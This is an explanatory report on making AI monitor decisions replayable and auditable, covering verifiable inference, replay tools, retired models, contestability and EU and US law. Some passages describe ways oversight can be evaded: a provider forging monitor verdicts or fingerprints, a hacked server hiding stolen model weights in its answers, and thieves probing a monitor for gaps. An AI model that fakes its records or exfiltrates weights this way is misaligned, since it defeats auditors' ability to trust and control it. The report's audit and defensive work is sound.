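The divergence is zero if the auditor's calculation picks the recorded token, and it grows as that token's total falls further below the total for the auditor's choice. In the earlier example of repeatable sampling, at temperature 1, the totals were −0.833 for "block" and −0.532 for "allow", so the divergence is zero if the recorded token is "allow" and 0.301 if it is "block". A divergence of 0.301 could mean that somebody altered the record or ran a different model, but rounding can also reverse gaps of that size, so one token is weak evidence.

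The test therefore averages over many tokens. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly when the same model ran correctly on both sides, so most of the evidence comes from a few tokens. Karvonen and colleagues scored how well the average separated honest from altered set-ups, with 1 as a perfect score, considering only thresholds that wrongly flag at most 1% of honest batches. The test scored above 0.999 within 300 tokens when the model's weights had been compressed to four bits. Smaller changes, such as storing the KV cache in an 8-bit format, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. On Qwen3-30B, the standard version of the test could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 when the honest runs came from a mixture of GPUs.

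A monitor that answers in one word produces far too little text for an auditor to check a single decision. Pooling its verdicts from June could show that the company was running the model it claimed to run, but would give the auditor little evidence about why one email was blocked. The auditor has a better chance of checking an individual case if the monitor writes several thousand tokens of reasoning.

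Another approach needs fewer tokens but has to start during the original run. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) stores a fingerprint of the model's internal state every 32 tokens. The fingerprint is made from the 128 largest numbers in the final layer, because rounding affects large numbers less than small ones. The auditor recomputes the state and counts how many of the 128 have a different floating-point exponent, and the check fails if more than 38 do. Honest reruns across different GPUs and attention software had at most 28 mismatches, while runs with instructions secretly added to the prompt had at least 67. The full test, which also compares the numbers' remaining digits, made no errors in the researchers' experiments, although they expect slight changes to a prompt or a model to be harder to catch. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a project that trained a model on computers run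 by strangers, used TOPLOC to check their work. The checks can be random samples, because a contributor who doesn't know which outputs will be checked has a reason to be honest about all of them.

TOPLOC has a serious gap for oversight decisions because it does not check how the server chose the tokens. Karvonen and colleagues explain that a provider could write any text, run the model over it and store a valid fingerprint. A company could fake a "block" verdict this way. A recorded seed makes this much harder, since the auditor can test whether the model would have chosen that word. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) use the same constraint against a hacked server that hides stolen model weights in its answers. They estimate that, on Qwen3-30B, the server could use less than 0.5% of the information it sends out to hide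 weights. They give the false-positive rate as below 1% in one place and 0.01% in another, a hundredfold difference that would matter to anyone checking millions of verdicts.

All these tests require the model's weights, so a customer who rents a closed model can't run them. The customer could check a cryptographic proof without the weights, but producing one is still very slow. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), verifying a proof for Llama-2-70B took 46 seconds, but running the model and producing the proof took about 13.9 hours. The proof covered only five of the 163 pieces into which the system had divided the computation.

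### Rerunning only part of a case

The IT department may care less about repeating the June verdict than about whether a revised policy would have let the email through. Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, describe a method for this called cut-point replay. Their software records the inputs and outputs each time an agent calls a model, calls a tool or chooses its next step. A developer can later run some of these points live with new code, while the software supplies the recorded responses at the others. The IT department could take the agent's request and the supplier register's answer from the June record and run only the monitor live, with its new policy. Changes to the register since June would not affect the result, and nobody would have to resend the email.

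Replaying every response from the record cannot show whether a fix works. In one of Chawla and Koul's six test incidents, an agent was asked to sell about $1,000 worth of shares but sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. Full playback returns the recorded sale even if a developer has since added a limit to the trading tool. Cut-point replay ran the tool itself. In all six incidents, it failed the faulty code and passed the corrected code, while full playback failed both versions.

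Chawla and Koul then made 192 small changes to the corrected tools. Cut-point replay caught every change that let the recorded unsafe action through. But 110 of the changes did not affect how the tool handled the recorded input, so no test based on these recordings could have caught them. Similarly, a replay of the manager's email can show how a revised monitor treats that email, but not whether the revision would let a data thief's email out.

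All six incidents used simulated models with fixed answers, so the experiment did not test the method on a model whose answers vary. A live monitor could return different verdicts on different runs, so a replay might need several runs. The monitor might also look up something it did not look up in June, for which the record has no response. Chronicle stops with an error if the number of calls to a recorded point changes, but it does not detect a change in their order.

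### Retired models

Once a provider retires a rented model, even a perfect record does not allow a rerun, because every request fails from the shutdown date (*When the Model Retires*, 2026). *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) raises the same concern about medical papers that properly report the model's name, version, access date and prompts. Retirement can come quickly. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, measured eight models through a commercial service, which withdrew four of them within ten weeks. Another model had returned no results during the study. Sarkar suspects that a time limit in the test program was the cause, but can't check because that model is no longer available either.

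The models in Sarkar's study were open, so anyone with the weights could still run them elsewhere. If the manager's company rents a closed model, the auditor who arrives in November may be limited to playback. The company can reduce this loss by rerunning disputed cases before an announced shutdown and keeping the results. It should also save its own copy of each request and response when the monitor makes the decision, because the provider deletes its logs on its own schedule.

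### Deletion and storage

The record of the blocked email contains the names, addresses and balances of several hundred customers. Keeping it gives the company a second copy of the data the monitor was protecting. Privacy law may require the company to delete that copy after a time or when a customer asks.

Chronicle removes secrets and personal data before it stores anything, which is safe but changes the input. If the monitor blocked the email because of the balances, it might well allow the email when rerun on a spreadsheet without them. Mandato stores a hash in place of a sensitive value, so that anyone who still has the original can later prove that the system used it. This limits the number of copies, but a rerun is still possible only if somebody kept the original.

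aiAuthZ encrypts the sensitive contents of its log and erases them after a set period. The hash chain covers only fingerprints of the contents, so it can still be verified after the erasure. The company can then prove that the monitor blocked an email on 3 June, but nobody can play back or rerun the decision. The manager can therefore have her case re-examined only until the erasure date, and if the company erases contents after 30 days, an auditor who arrives in November could not replay the decision.

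The storage needed depends mainly on how much of the model's internal state the company keeps. In Chronicle's small simulated incidents, each recorded step took at most 1.44 kilobytes. Real prompts with attached files would take more, but text takes up little space. According to Ong and colleagues, keeping the complete final-layer state for 100,000 answers of 4,096 tokens from a 70-billion-parameter model would take 6.7 terabytes. TOPLOC's fingerprints, at eight bytes per token, would take about 3.3 gigabytes for the same answers. The weights of such a model occupy about 140 gigabytes in a 16-bit format, but the company needs only one copy for each version of the monitor.

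## What do auditors and affected people gain from a decision that can be rerun?

Keeping the records needed to rerun a decision costs money and leaves a second copy of private data on the company's servers, so it is only justified if someone benefits. The auditor, the manager and the IT department would each use a rerun differently, and some of these uses are better justified than others. A lawsuit by Houston schoolteachers shows what people can lose when nobody outside the vendor can redo the calculation.

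### The Houston teachers' case

From 2011 to 2015, the Houston school district judged many teachers partly by their students' progress in standardised tests. According to the *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, a program from the software company SAS compared the average progress of each teacher's students with the state average, then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty. The resulting score put the teacher in one of five bands, with −1.99 counting as "below" and −2.01 as "well below". The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of teachers with an ineffective rating, and it could refuse to renew a contract because of low scores.

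SAS kept the program secret even from the district, which never checked the scores. The district conceded that teachers could not reproduce their own scores. The teachers' expert could not reproduce them either, despite having much more access to the code. If a teacher found a mistake, the district would not promptly correct it, because it would have to pay for a new analysis of all its teachers, which might change everyone else's scores.

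The court relied on *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration*, a 1982 case in which two air traffic controllers lost their jobs after a laboratory found traces of cocaine in their urine. An appeals court overturned the dismissals because the samples no longer existed and the controllers could not have them retested. The Houston court agreed that teachers, too, were entitled to test the evidence against them. In May 2017, it refused to rule for the district before trial on procedural due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure before the state takes away something like a job. It did not order SAS to publish the program. The court reasoned that if a public body can't use a secret program and still give its employees due process, it should drop the policy, and the program can stay secret.

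The teachers lost their other claims, including the claim that the scores had no rational connection to good teaching. The court treated that claim separately from whether SAS had calculated the scores correctly by its own method. Reproducing a score could only have settled whether the calculation was correct.

The district settled that October, agreeing to pay $237,000 in legal fees and to stop using "unverifiable" scores as a basis for firing teachers (Loewus 2017, *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores*). It had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016. According to the union's statement, *Federal Suit Settlement* (AFT), the ban applies as long as a teacher cannot independently test or challenge the score. The district could presumably still adopt a scoring system that teachers can check.

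Nothing in the opinion suggests that the program gave different scores when SAS ran it twice on the same data. The teachers lacked access, and making a monitor deterministic does not give anyone access to it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines auditability as keeping an agent's decisions reconstructible and verifiable by "authorised parties". The manager benefits directly only if she, or someone acting for her, is an authorised party.

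### Confirming that the stated policy produced the verdict

If an auditor reruns the June monitor on the June email and gets an identical output, the recorded model, prompt and policy do produce a block. The company therefore probably did not use a different model or write the verdict in afterwards. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) describes a control layer that checks agents' actions against a policy before they run. A separate script used the log to reconstruct the layer's decisions on 7,500 actions, and every one matched. All 7,500 were harmless actions that the system had allowed, so the test did not cover blocks, the decisions people are most likely to dispute.

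A rerun that matches the original verdict is most informative for a policy engine, because the auditor can also read the rule that applied. In a model-based monitor, the policy is only one part of the prompt. A monitor that blocked every email with an attachment, regardless of the policy, would still pass this test. To find out whether the policy affected the verdict, the auditor has to change the policy, for example by adding that accountants under contract may receive customer data, and see whether the verdict changes.

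### Changing one fact

The IT department may want to know whether the customers' balances caused the block. An engineer could delete that column and rerun the case. Chawla and Koul's cut-point replay would suit this experiment. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes similar software with a strict mode that detects hidden inputs. If a step reads the computer's clock, for instance, the replay fails and identifies the step.

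If the monitor's verdicts vary from run to run, a single comparison proves little. Suppose it blocks the email on 60% of runs, with or without the balances. The edited email would get through 40% of the time, and the engineer might wrongly conclude that the balances had caused the block. Even if deleting them did lower the block rate from 60% to 40%, the engineer would need about 97 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level. With exactly repeatable inference and the same seed, one run of each version shows whether the deletion changed the verdict.

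It doesn't quite show that the balances mattered, though. In a close case, deleting even an empty row might flip the verdict, so the engineer should also try some irrelevant edits and a few other seeds.

In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) proposes giving affected people a right to run such tests themselves, by submitting up to 50 altered versions of their case to the version of the model that made the decision. In an invented example, a hiring program gives a 58-year-old engineer a score of 0.42, below the cut-off of 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, the score rises to 0.71, and the employer has to justify the difference. If the employer has deleted the version of the model that scored her, the presumption is in her favour.

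Stewart's proposal has to allow for noise, so a single change counts only if it moves the person's ranking by more than 15 percentile points, unless the case is close to the cut-off or the change reverses the outcome. Stewart chose that figure partly because informal tests suggested that rankings for equivalent inputs can differ by 2 to 5 points. A repeatable system might justify a lower threshold, although some of that variation probably comes from differences in wording and would remain. Stewart would also restrict testing in areas such as fraud detection to licensed representatives acting on people's behalf. A monitor that guards against data theft needs similar protection, or a thief could use the tests to find an email that gets through.

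### Showing that like cases were treated differently

The manager is fairly sure that a similar email went through in the spring. If the company kept both emails and both versions of the monitor, the auditor can run both emails through both versions. If the spring version allows both emails and the June version blocks both, the change of monitor explains the different outcomes. If both versions allow the spring email and block the June one, the auditor should look for a difference between the emails. If the verdicts vary with the random seed, the June email may have been blocked by chance.

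None of these results shows which verdict was right. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that when two similar cases get different decisions, a person can infer at most that there is an error somewhere nearby. There may be no error, since a lender can properly refuse a 17-year-old and accept an otherwise similar 18-year-old. In the manager's case, the spring verdict may have been the mistake, and the company might respond by blocking both emails.

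People can often show unequal treatment without rerunning a decision. Stewart cites iTutorGroup, whose hiring software filtered out applicants over 55. The US agency that enforces employment discrimination law found the pattern by comparing outcomes across many applications, and the company settled for $365,000.

Stewart also examined 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions, of which 120 had been resolved. People with at least some access to evidence succeeded in 101 of 109 cases, and those without it succeeded in 1 of 11. Four people received a detailed explanation but no evidence, and all four lost. As Stewart acknowledges, strong cases may be more likely to obtain evidence, and lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, so the figures don't show that access caused the success. One researcher coded every case, and one table lists 10 failed cases without access while another lists 12.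 "Evidence" also included statistics, individual scores and source code, so the comparison supports access to evidence in general, but we can learn little from it about reruns in particular.

### Trying a new policy on old decisions

An operator can test a new policy on old cases before adopting it. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) does this with actions proposed by AI agents. It collects each proposal once and runs it through many alternative sets of rules and budgets. The comparison is valid only because the decision step is deterministic, so that step isn't allowed to use a language model to resolve ambiguities.

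The manager's company could similarly run 10,000 old emails through version 13 of its customer data policy. If its monitor has a flip rate of 5%, about 500 verdicts would change even under the old policy. The company might see 600 changes under the new policy and not know which ones the policy caused. Exact inference removes that background variation. But any change to the text can still flip a close verdict, as Weng and colleagues found when they reworded policies without changing their meaning. The company could estimate this effect by testing a reworded copy of the old policy.

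Old cases also can't show how agents would respond to new rules. An agent that faces a stricter monitor may try another route, such as uploading the spreadsheet to a shared drive, and the old emails contain no record of that attempt.

### The verdicts that did not happen

A recorded seed can hide how much the manager's case depended on chance, as happened with the near-tie that new kernels turned into a permanent block. If the monitor would block her email with only 55 seeds out of 100, every rerun with the recorded seed would still return "block". A lottery can be fair if people agree to it and can check the draw, but nobody at the company chose to decide her case by lottery.

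In *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code*, Cooper, Frankle and De Sa (2022) argue that law should consider the distribution of possible outcomes as well as the outcome that occurred. They focus mainly on training. If a lender trains a credit model many times on different samples of its data, it gets many slightly different models, and each applicant has a range of possible scores. Two applicants' ranges may overlap, so that some models distinguish between them and others do not. The lender's choice of one model determines every applicant's score.

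A fixed seed may not prevent this. Cooper and colleagues cite an experiment in which Qian and colleagues repeated a training procedure with the same data and seed. Measures of the resulting models' fairness varied by up to 12.6%. In some cases, one model met a US legal standard for fairness and another did not.

Cooper and colleagues also question the idea that "code is law", which treats software as fixed rules that govern behaviour much as laws do. Machine-learning code doesn't fit this idea because training it again can produce different rules. Cooper and colleagues treat a model as deterministic once someone has chosen it, but a language model monitor can add further chance each time it runs. The manager's verdict then depends on both the model that training happened to produce and the particular run.

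Freiesleben and colleagues show how this distribution can help someone contest a decision. Suppose a share p of equally good models would block an email and the rest would allow it. Whichever verdict is correct, a model picked at random has a probability of being wrong of at least

min(p, 1 − p)

The same arithmetic applies to repeated runs of one monitor. If it blocks the manager's email with 55% of seeds, a single run has at least a 45% chance of being wrong. If it blocks the email every time, that minimum is zero, although every verdict could still be wrong.

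An auditor should rerun the case with the recorded seed to check the record, and with new seeds to find out how much the verdict depended on chance.

### Reasons, evidence and a fresh reviewer

Even with all these reruns, the manager might not get the block lifted. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) distinguishes an explanation, which describes how a decision arose, from a justification, which gives reasons for accepting it. A rerun can help explain the decision, but it can't show that the company was right to block the email.

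Freiesleben and colleagues identify two other kinds of evidence that should, by a company's own standards, lead it to reverse a decision. One is evidence that the decision relied on a wrong fact. Here, the monitor used a supplier register that showed no current contract with the accountants. If the manager can prove that the entry was out of date, the company can correct it and rerun the case. If the monitor now allows the email, the company has no good reason to keep blocking it, unless it distrusts its own monitor.

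The other is relevant evidence that the original decision did not consider. A student accused of cheating can show a professor earlier drafts of an essay. The manager might have a letter in which the customers agreed to share their details with the accountants. A rerun on the stored inputs would not include the letter, so she needs a reviewer who can take it into account.

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) separates information sufficient to trigger a review from information sufficient to overturn a decision. A verdict that changes with the random seed should be enough to trigger a review, because it shows a serious possibility of error, but it would not be enough to release several hundred customers' balances.

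*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that people accept decisions when they can obtain an impartial reconsideration, and that this reconsideration must be "more than theatrical". A deterministic monitor rerun on the same inputs can only return the same verdict, so a rerun would be pointless as an appeal for the manager. She needs a reviewer who can disagree with the monitor and has the authority to send the email.

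### How much human reviewers vary

A different reviewer might also reach a different verdict by chance. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* reports a study in which an insurer's underwriters priced identical policies. The median difference between their prices was 55%. Insurance Thought Leadership gives the example of one underwriter setting an annual premium of $9,500 and another $16,700, a difference of 55% of their average. Claims adjusters assessing identical claims differed by a median of 43%. When the researchers asked 828 executives in various industries how much they expected expert judgments to vary, the median answer was 10%.

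Judges vary too. Next Big Idea Club's *Noise*, a book summary, describes a study of criminal sentencing in which the average sentence was seven years and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years. Agreeing on principles may not reduce this variation much. In a sentencing study by the Federal Judicial Center, judges disagreed about how to treat some issues, but these disagreements had no noticeable effect on the overall disparity.

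These figures can't be compared directly with a monitor's flip rate, because they measure differences in prices and sentences rather than changes of verdict. They also compare different people, which is more like comparing two models than rerunning one. A closer equivalent to a rerun would be one person seeing the same problem twice, and Daniel Kahneman, who co-wrote *Noise*, told McKinsey Quarterly that variation occurs there too. Still, a company that replaced its monitor with a rota of human reviewers could easily get less consistent verdicts.

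The case for a human reviewer therefore can't rest on consistency. Cooper and colleagues point out that people in the legal system have to explain their decisions and answer questions about them, which helps to remove arbitrary decisions over time. A reviewer at the manager's company could ask her what she meant, read the contract and later defend the decision to her or the auditor.

### When a fuller record makes review worse

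*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a reviewer decides better with a fuller account of how the original decision was made. The study used five language models as overseers, 19 compliance tasks and 4,551 judgments. In one task, a user asked for a French restaurant in Nashville with good food, good service and reasonable prices. An assistant recommended either a suitable restaurant or one that failed one of the criteria. The overseer had to accept or reject the recommendation, and always had customer reviews that revealed any failure.

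The researchers varied the assistant's account of its checking. Every overseer judged each recommendation with no account, with a four-step summary, and with each of two longer accounts that went through every criterion. In the longest account, the assistant also claimed to have checked one criterion a second time. When the recommendation was wrong, that was the criterion it failed.

The overseers rejected more than 99% of the wrong recommendations at every level of detail. But when the reviews did not identify the restaurant they described, the overseers also rejected 39% of correct recommendations with no account and 60% with either of the longer accounts. The increase was largest for Qwen3-Next-80B, from 58% without an account to 96% with the longest. Its confidence was almost the same whether it rejected or accepted correct recommendations. The rates for two Claude Opus models rose much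 less, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%.

Labelling each review with the restaurant's name reduced Qwen's false-alarm rate with the longest account from 96% to 65%. Without labels, about 60% of all false alarms included a complaint that it was unclear which restaurant a review described, and this complaint disappeared when labels were added. Even with labels, the three open-weight models made more false alarms as the account grew longer. In many of these false alarms, the overseer rejected a restaurant because no review confirmed that the restaurant met one of the criteria.

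Rerunning the overseers would not have exposed most of these errors. Each overseer judged every version of a task three times. The two Opus models changed their decision in only about 1% of cases and repeated most of their false alarms.

The accounts were generated from templates, not taken from real logs of an agent's work. The evidence of each error was also easy to see, and the overseers caught nearly all the errors without any account, so a longer one could hardly improve the result. A longer account might help when an error is harder to find. The experiment therefore doesn't justify keeping a thinner record, but it does suggest being selective about what a reviewer sees first. Chen and colleagues recommend removing or summarising the account for models that are prone to this effect. In the manager's appeal, the company could give the reviewer the email, the policy and the contract, all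 clearly labelled, and hold back the monitor's reasoning until the reviewer has formed a view.

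## Do laws and regulators require decisions to be replayable?

If the manager demanded a rerun of the blocked email, her company would probably have no legal duty to provide one. Laws and regulators make four kinds of demand on automated decisions: keep a record, give reasons, perform consistently, and reproduce the result. The first three are common in European and US rules. The fourth is rare, and the closest rules apply to documents or transactions rather than a model's decisions.

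### The EU AI Act

Most duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are used for a purpose listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring or policing. Others are high-risk because they are part of a product, such as a medical device or a lift, covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. Under the Act, the company that develops a system is its provider, and the organisation that uses it is its deployer.

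Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The logs must help people spot dangerous situations and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works. The article sets minimum contents for the logs only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a police database. Those logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result.

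The list doesn't include inputs that led to no match, so an auditor who asks why the system missed someone may have nothing to rerun. It also omits the model version, settings and seed, which are all needed to replay a language model monitor.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers, unless other law provides otherwise. If the manager's monitor were a high-risk system, its logs would still have to exist when the auditor arrived five months after the block, but they might lack the fact the auditor needed. The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills* (2026) warns that organisations may satisfy the rules with documentation that can't be used to answer questions about a single case. It proposes a test, absent from the Act, in which an organisation has to reconstruct one real outcome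 from its records within a short time.

The demand for consistency comes from Article 15, which, as given on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to "perform consistently in those respects". This most naturally refers to overall performance, which can stay the same while individual verdicts change.

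The article could also be read more strictly, because it covers resilience to "inconsistencies", and two different verdicts on the same email could count as an inconsistency. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the article's robustness provisions. Technical standards may eventually settle what consistency means.

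Article 86 lets people demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision, according to RGPD's *Article 86*, an unofficial copy of the text. This right applies when a deployer bases the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one used in critical infrastructure. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, who must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from a European consumer organisation, argues that these explanations must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. But a deployer could give a clear explanation without letting anyone rerun the system to check it.

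### When these duties start

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed Articles 12, 15, 19 and 26 to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for those in Annex I products. A system already on the market when its date arrives is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

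The postponement names only parts of Chapter III, and the European Commission's *Article 86* page places Article 86 in Chapter IX. The right to an explanation has therefore formally applied since the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. But it covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among the postponed parts. A deployer could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027. Until a court decides, nobody can be sure of getting an explanation under Article 86.

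The Omnibus also lets the AI Office, which enforces parts of the Act for the European Commission, order a company to provide access to its AI system and keep all the data and documents needed to assess compliance. This power mainly covers systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, which would probably include a coding agent with a built-in monitor. Investigators could then try to rerun the monitor on an old case. They would succeed only if the company still had the old version and its inference was repeatable, but the Omnibus does not require repeatable inference.

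### When a monitor is itself covered

The Act has no category for monitors, so each one's status depends on what it is for and what it is part of. The table gives the most likely status of six hypothetical monitors.

| Monitor | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Policy engine that applies hand-written rules to outgoing email | Not an AI system | It carries out people's rules and infers nothing |
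| Language model that blocks the manager's email | AI system, but not high-risk | Checking an agent's emails is not a purpose in Annex III |
| The same model, when the company uses its verdicts to rate the manager | High-risk from December 2027 | Annex III includes monitoring and evaluating workers' behaviour |
| Monitor built into an agent that ranks job applicants | Part of a high-risk system from December 2027 | The provider has to log relevant events in the system as a whole |
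| Monitor that stops an AI-controlled infusion pump from giving a dangerous dose | High-risk from August 2028 | It is a safety component of a medical device that needs outside assessment |
| Monitor that stops a factory robot from hitting a worker | Outside Articles 12 and 15 | The Omnibus moved machinery to a part of Annex I where these articles do not apply |

The first row follows from the Act's definition of an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate its output. According to the Act's introductory recitals, systems based only on rules written by people to carry out operations automatically should fall outside this definition. So monitors that only follow such rules, which are the easiest to replay, are also the most likely to fall outside the Act's logging duty.

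For product safety, the Omnibus says a component has a safety function if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. A monitor that prevents a company's AI from disclosing customers' balances outside the company protects their privacy, so it probably doesn't qualify. The infusion pump's monitor is more likely to qualify, though the Commission may limit some duties for medical devices and other products where existing safety law gives equivalent protection.

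The robot's monitor is still subject to some record-keeping rules. The EU's machinery regulation, as adopted in 2023, requires certain software-based safety systems to record data about their safety-related decisions. The manufacturer must ensure that this data is kept for a year, twice the AI Act's minimum. However, the data is only for showing a national authority that the machine complies with the regulation, and the rule gives an injured worker no right to it.

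### Data protection and a refused phone contract

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A company relying on a contract or consent must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

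One blocked email is unlikely to affect the manager significantly enough. A stronger case would be a monitor that closed a customer's bank account or locked a courier out of the app they get work through.

Article 15 of the GDPR separately entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed their finances as inadequate. The Court ruled that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data.

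Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this duty, because an ordinary person could not easily understand them. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer the extent to which different personal data would have changed the result. If the agency believed an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which would weigh the agency's interests against the customer's.

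The judgment doesn't require the agency to reproduce the score. But to say truthfully that a higher income would have changed the result, the agency has to know what its system would have returned for that income. As in the earlier example of deleting the customers' balances, that takes either repeatable inference or many reruns. A duty to give reasons can therefore create a practical need for replay even though it isn't written into the law.

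The ruling is also relevant to the explanations a language model gives for its own verdicts. The customer is entitled to the principles "actually applied", and the model's explanation may be plausible without describing them.

An opinion piece published by AlgoSoc before the AI Act was adopted concluded that the Act's right to an explanation could be useful even if the GDPR already contained one. One difference is that Article 86 of the Act also covers decisions a person makes based on a system's output, while Article 22 of the GDPR covers only solely automated ones. A company that has an employee confirm each of its monitor's verdicts might avoid Article 22 but not Article 86.

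### US banking guidance

The main US guidance on banks' use of models used to be SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued in 2011. It told banks to document models in enough detail for someone unfamiliar with them to understand how they worked. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced it on 17 April. The new guidance says more loosely that adequate documentation "helps to support" good risk management.

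SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. It excludes "deterministic rule-based processes" that are not based on such theories. A footnote also excludes generative and agentic AI models, describing them as novel and rapidly evolving.

The guidance therefore covers neither a policy engine with plain written rules nor a language model monitor. It still covers a trained classifier that scores payments for fraud, because that is a statistical model and doesn't generate text or act as an agent. Determinism alone doesn't exclude a system, since a fixed set of rules could still count as a model if its thresholds came from a statistical analysis of past fraud.

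For the models it covers, SR 26-2 recommends testing before use, comparing outputs with what later happened, and having independent experts challenge the models. These recommendations concern a model's general performance, so an examiner could find that a fraud classifier worked well without anyone reproducing the decision to stop one customer's payment.

The guidance also has little legal force. The FDIC, which insures bank deposits, adopted the same text, and its announcement, *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), says that failing to follow it will not in itself lead to supervisory criticism. Regulators can still act if a bank manages a model so poorly that it leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and SR 26-2 says banks should choose suitable controls for the systems it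 leaves out.

In April, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) said that the agencies planned to ask for information "in the near future" about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. They do not appear to have done so by early December. The OCC did publish advice for its own examiners, which its *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced on 4 November. The title uses the US government's new name for artificial intelligence, which comes from an executive order. The advice covers ordinary banking software as well as more advanced systems.

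The OCC (2026) advises examiners to judge a system by the possible consequences of its failure and how much freedom it has to act, not by how sophisticated it is. Its example is a simple rule-based agent that can initiate transactions, which could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts. By this standard, a deterministic monitor is not automatically less risky because it is deterministic. If it can release payments, a mistake in its rules could be costly even if the monitor applies them the same way every time.

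The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), lists non-determinism among the reasons a bank might adjust how often, how widely and how independently it checks a system. It also says thresholds for monitoring performance could reflect a system's expected variability. These suggestions treat variation as something to measure and manage. The framework sets no enforceable standards, so it can't require a bank to make decisions replayable.

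### Rules that come closer to requiring replay

US securities law has a rule about re-creating records, rather than decisions. Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission governs the records that brokers have to keep. Since amendments adopted in 2022, a broker that stores them electronically can either use storage that nobody can overwrite or erase, or keep a time-stamped audit trail of every change, from which it can re-create the original record if someone modifies or deletes it.

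Suppose a broker's monitor blocks an email and logs the decision in a record the broker must keep. If someone later changes "block" to "allow", a broker using the audit trail must be able to restore the original entry, but it doesn't have to show that the monitor would block the email again.

Article 72 of the EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/565 goes further. It requires investment firms to keep records that let a regulator reconstruct each key stage in the processing of each transaction. If a monitor approved a trade, the regulator would expect to find that approval recorded in sequence. Recorded playback would be enough to meet this requirement.

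In June 2018, France's Constitutional Council ruled that a public authority may not base a decision about an individual solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval. The authority must also be able to explain to the person, in detail and in an intelligible form, how the system processed their case. A language model with fixed weights might meet the first requirement because it doesn't revise its own rules, but the authority would fail the second if it could say only that the model had returned "refuse".

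The closest thing to a legal definition of determinism comes from medicine. In a discussion paper of April 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) described a "locked" algorithm as one that always gives the same result for the same input and does not change with use. It contrasted these with adaptive algorithms, which keep learning after release.

The definition combines two properties, and a system can have one without the other. A language model whose weights never change does not learn with use, but on a busy server it may still give different results for the same input. In that case it would meet only half of the definition. An adaptive system could give exactly repeatable results today but different ones after it has learned from tomorrow's patients.

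The FDA never turned this definition into a general requirement. The 2019 paper was a proposal for discussion, and the agency's later policy has focused on how devices change. Under guidance finalised in December 2024, a manufacturer can describe the changes it plans to make to an AI device and how it will test them, then make the authorised changes without a new application each time. It can do this without showing that the device returns identical results on every run.

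### How DNA software came to use chance

For years, criminal courts have accepted evidence from software that gives a slightly different answer each time it runs. A swab from a gun or a door handle often contains DNA from several people. The laboratory examines around 20 places in the genome, called loci, where people differ in how many times a short sequence repeats. Each person has two versions at each locus, and this pair is their genotype. A machine shows the versions in the sample as peaks, but it doesn't show which peak came from whom. Some peaks may be missing because there was too little DNA, and others may be artefacts.

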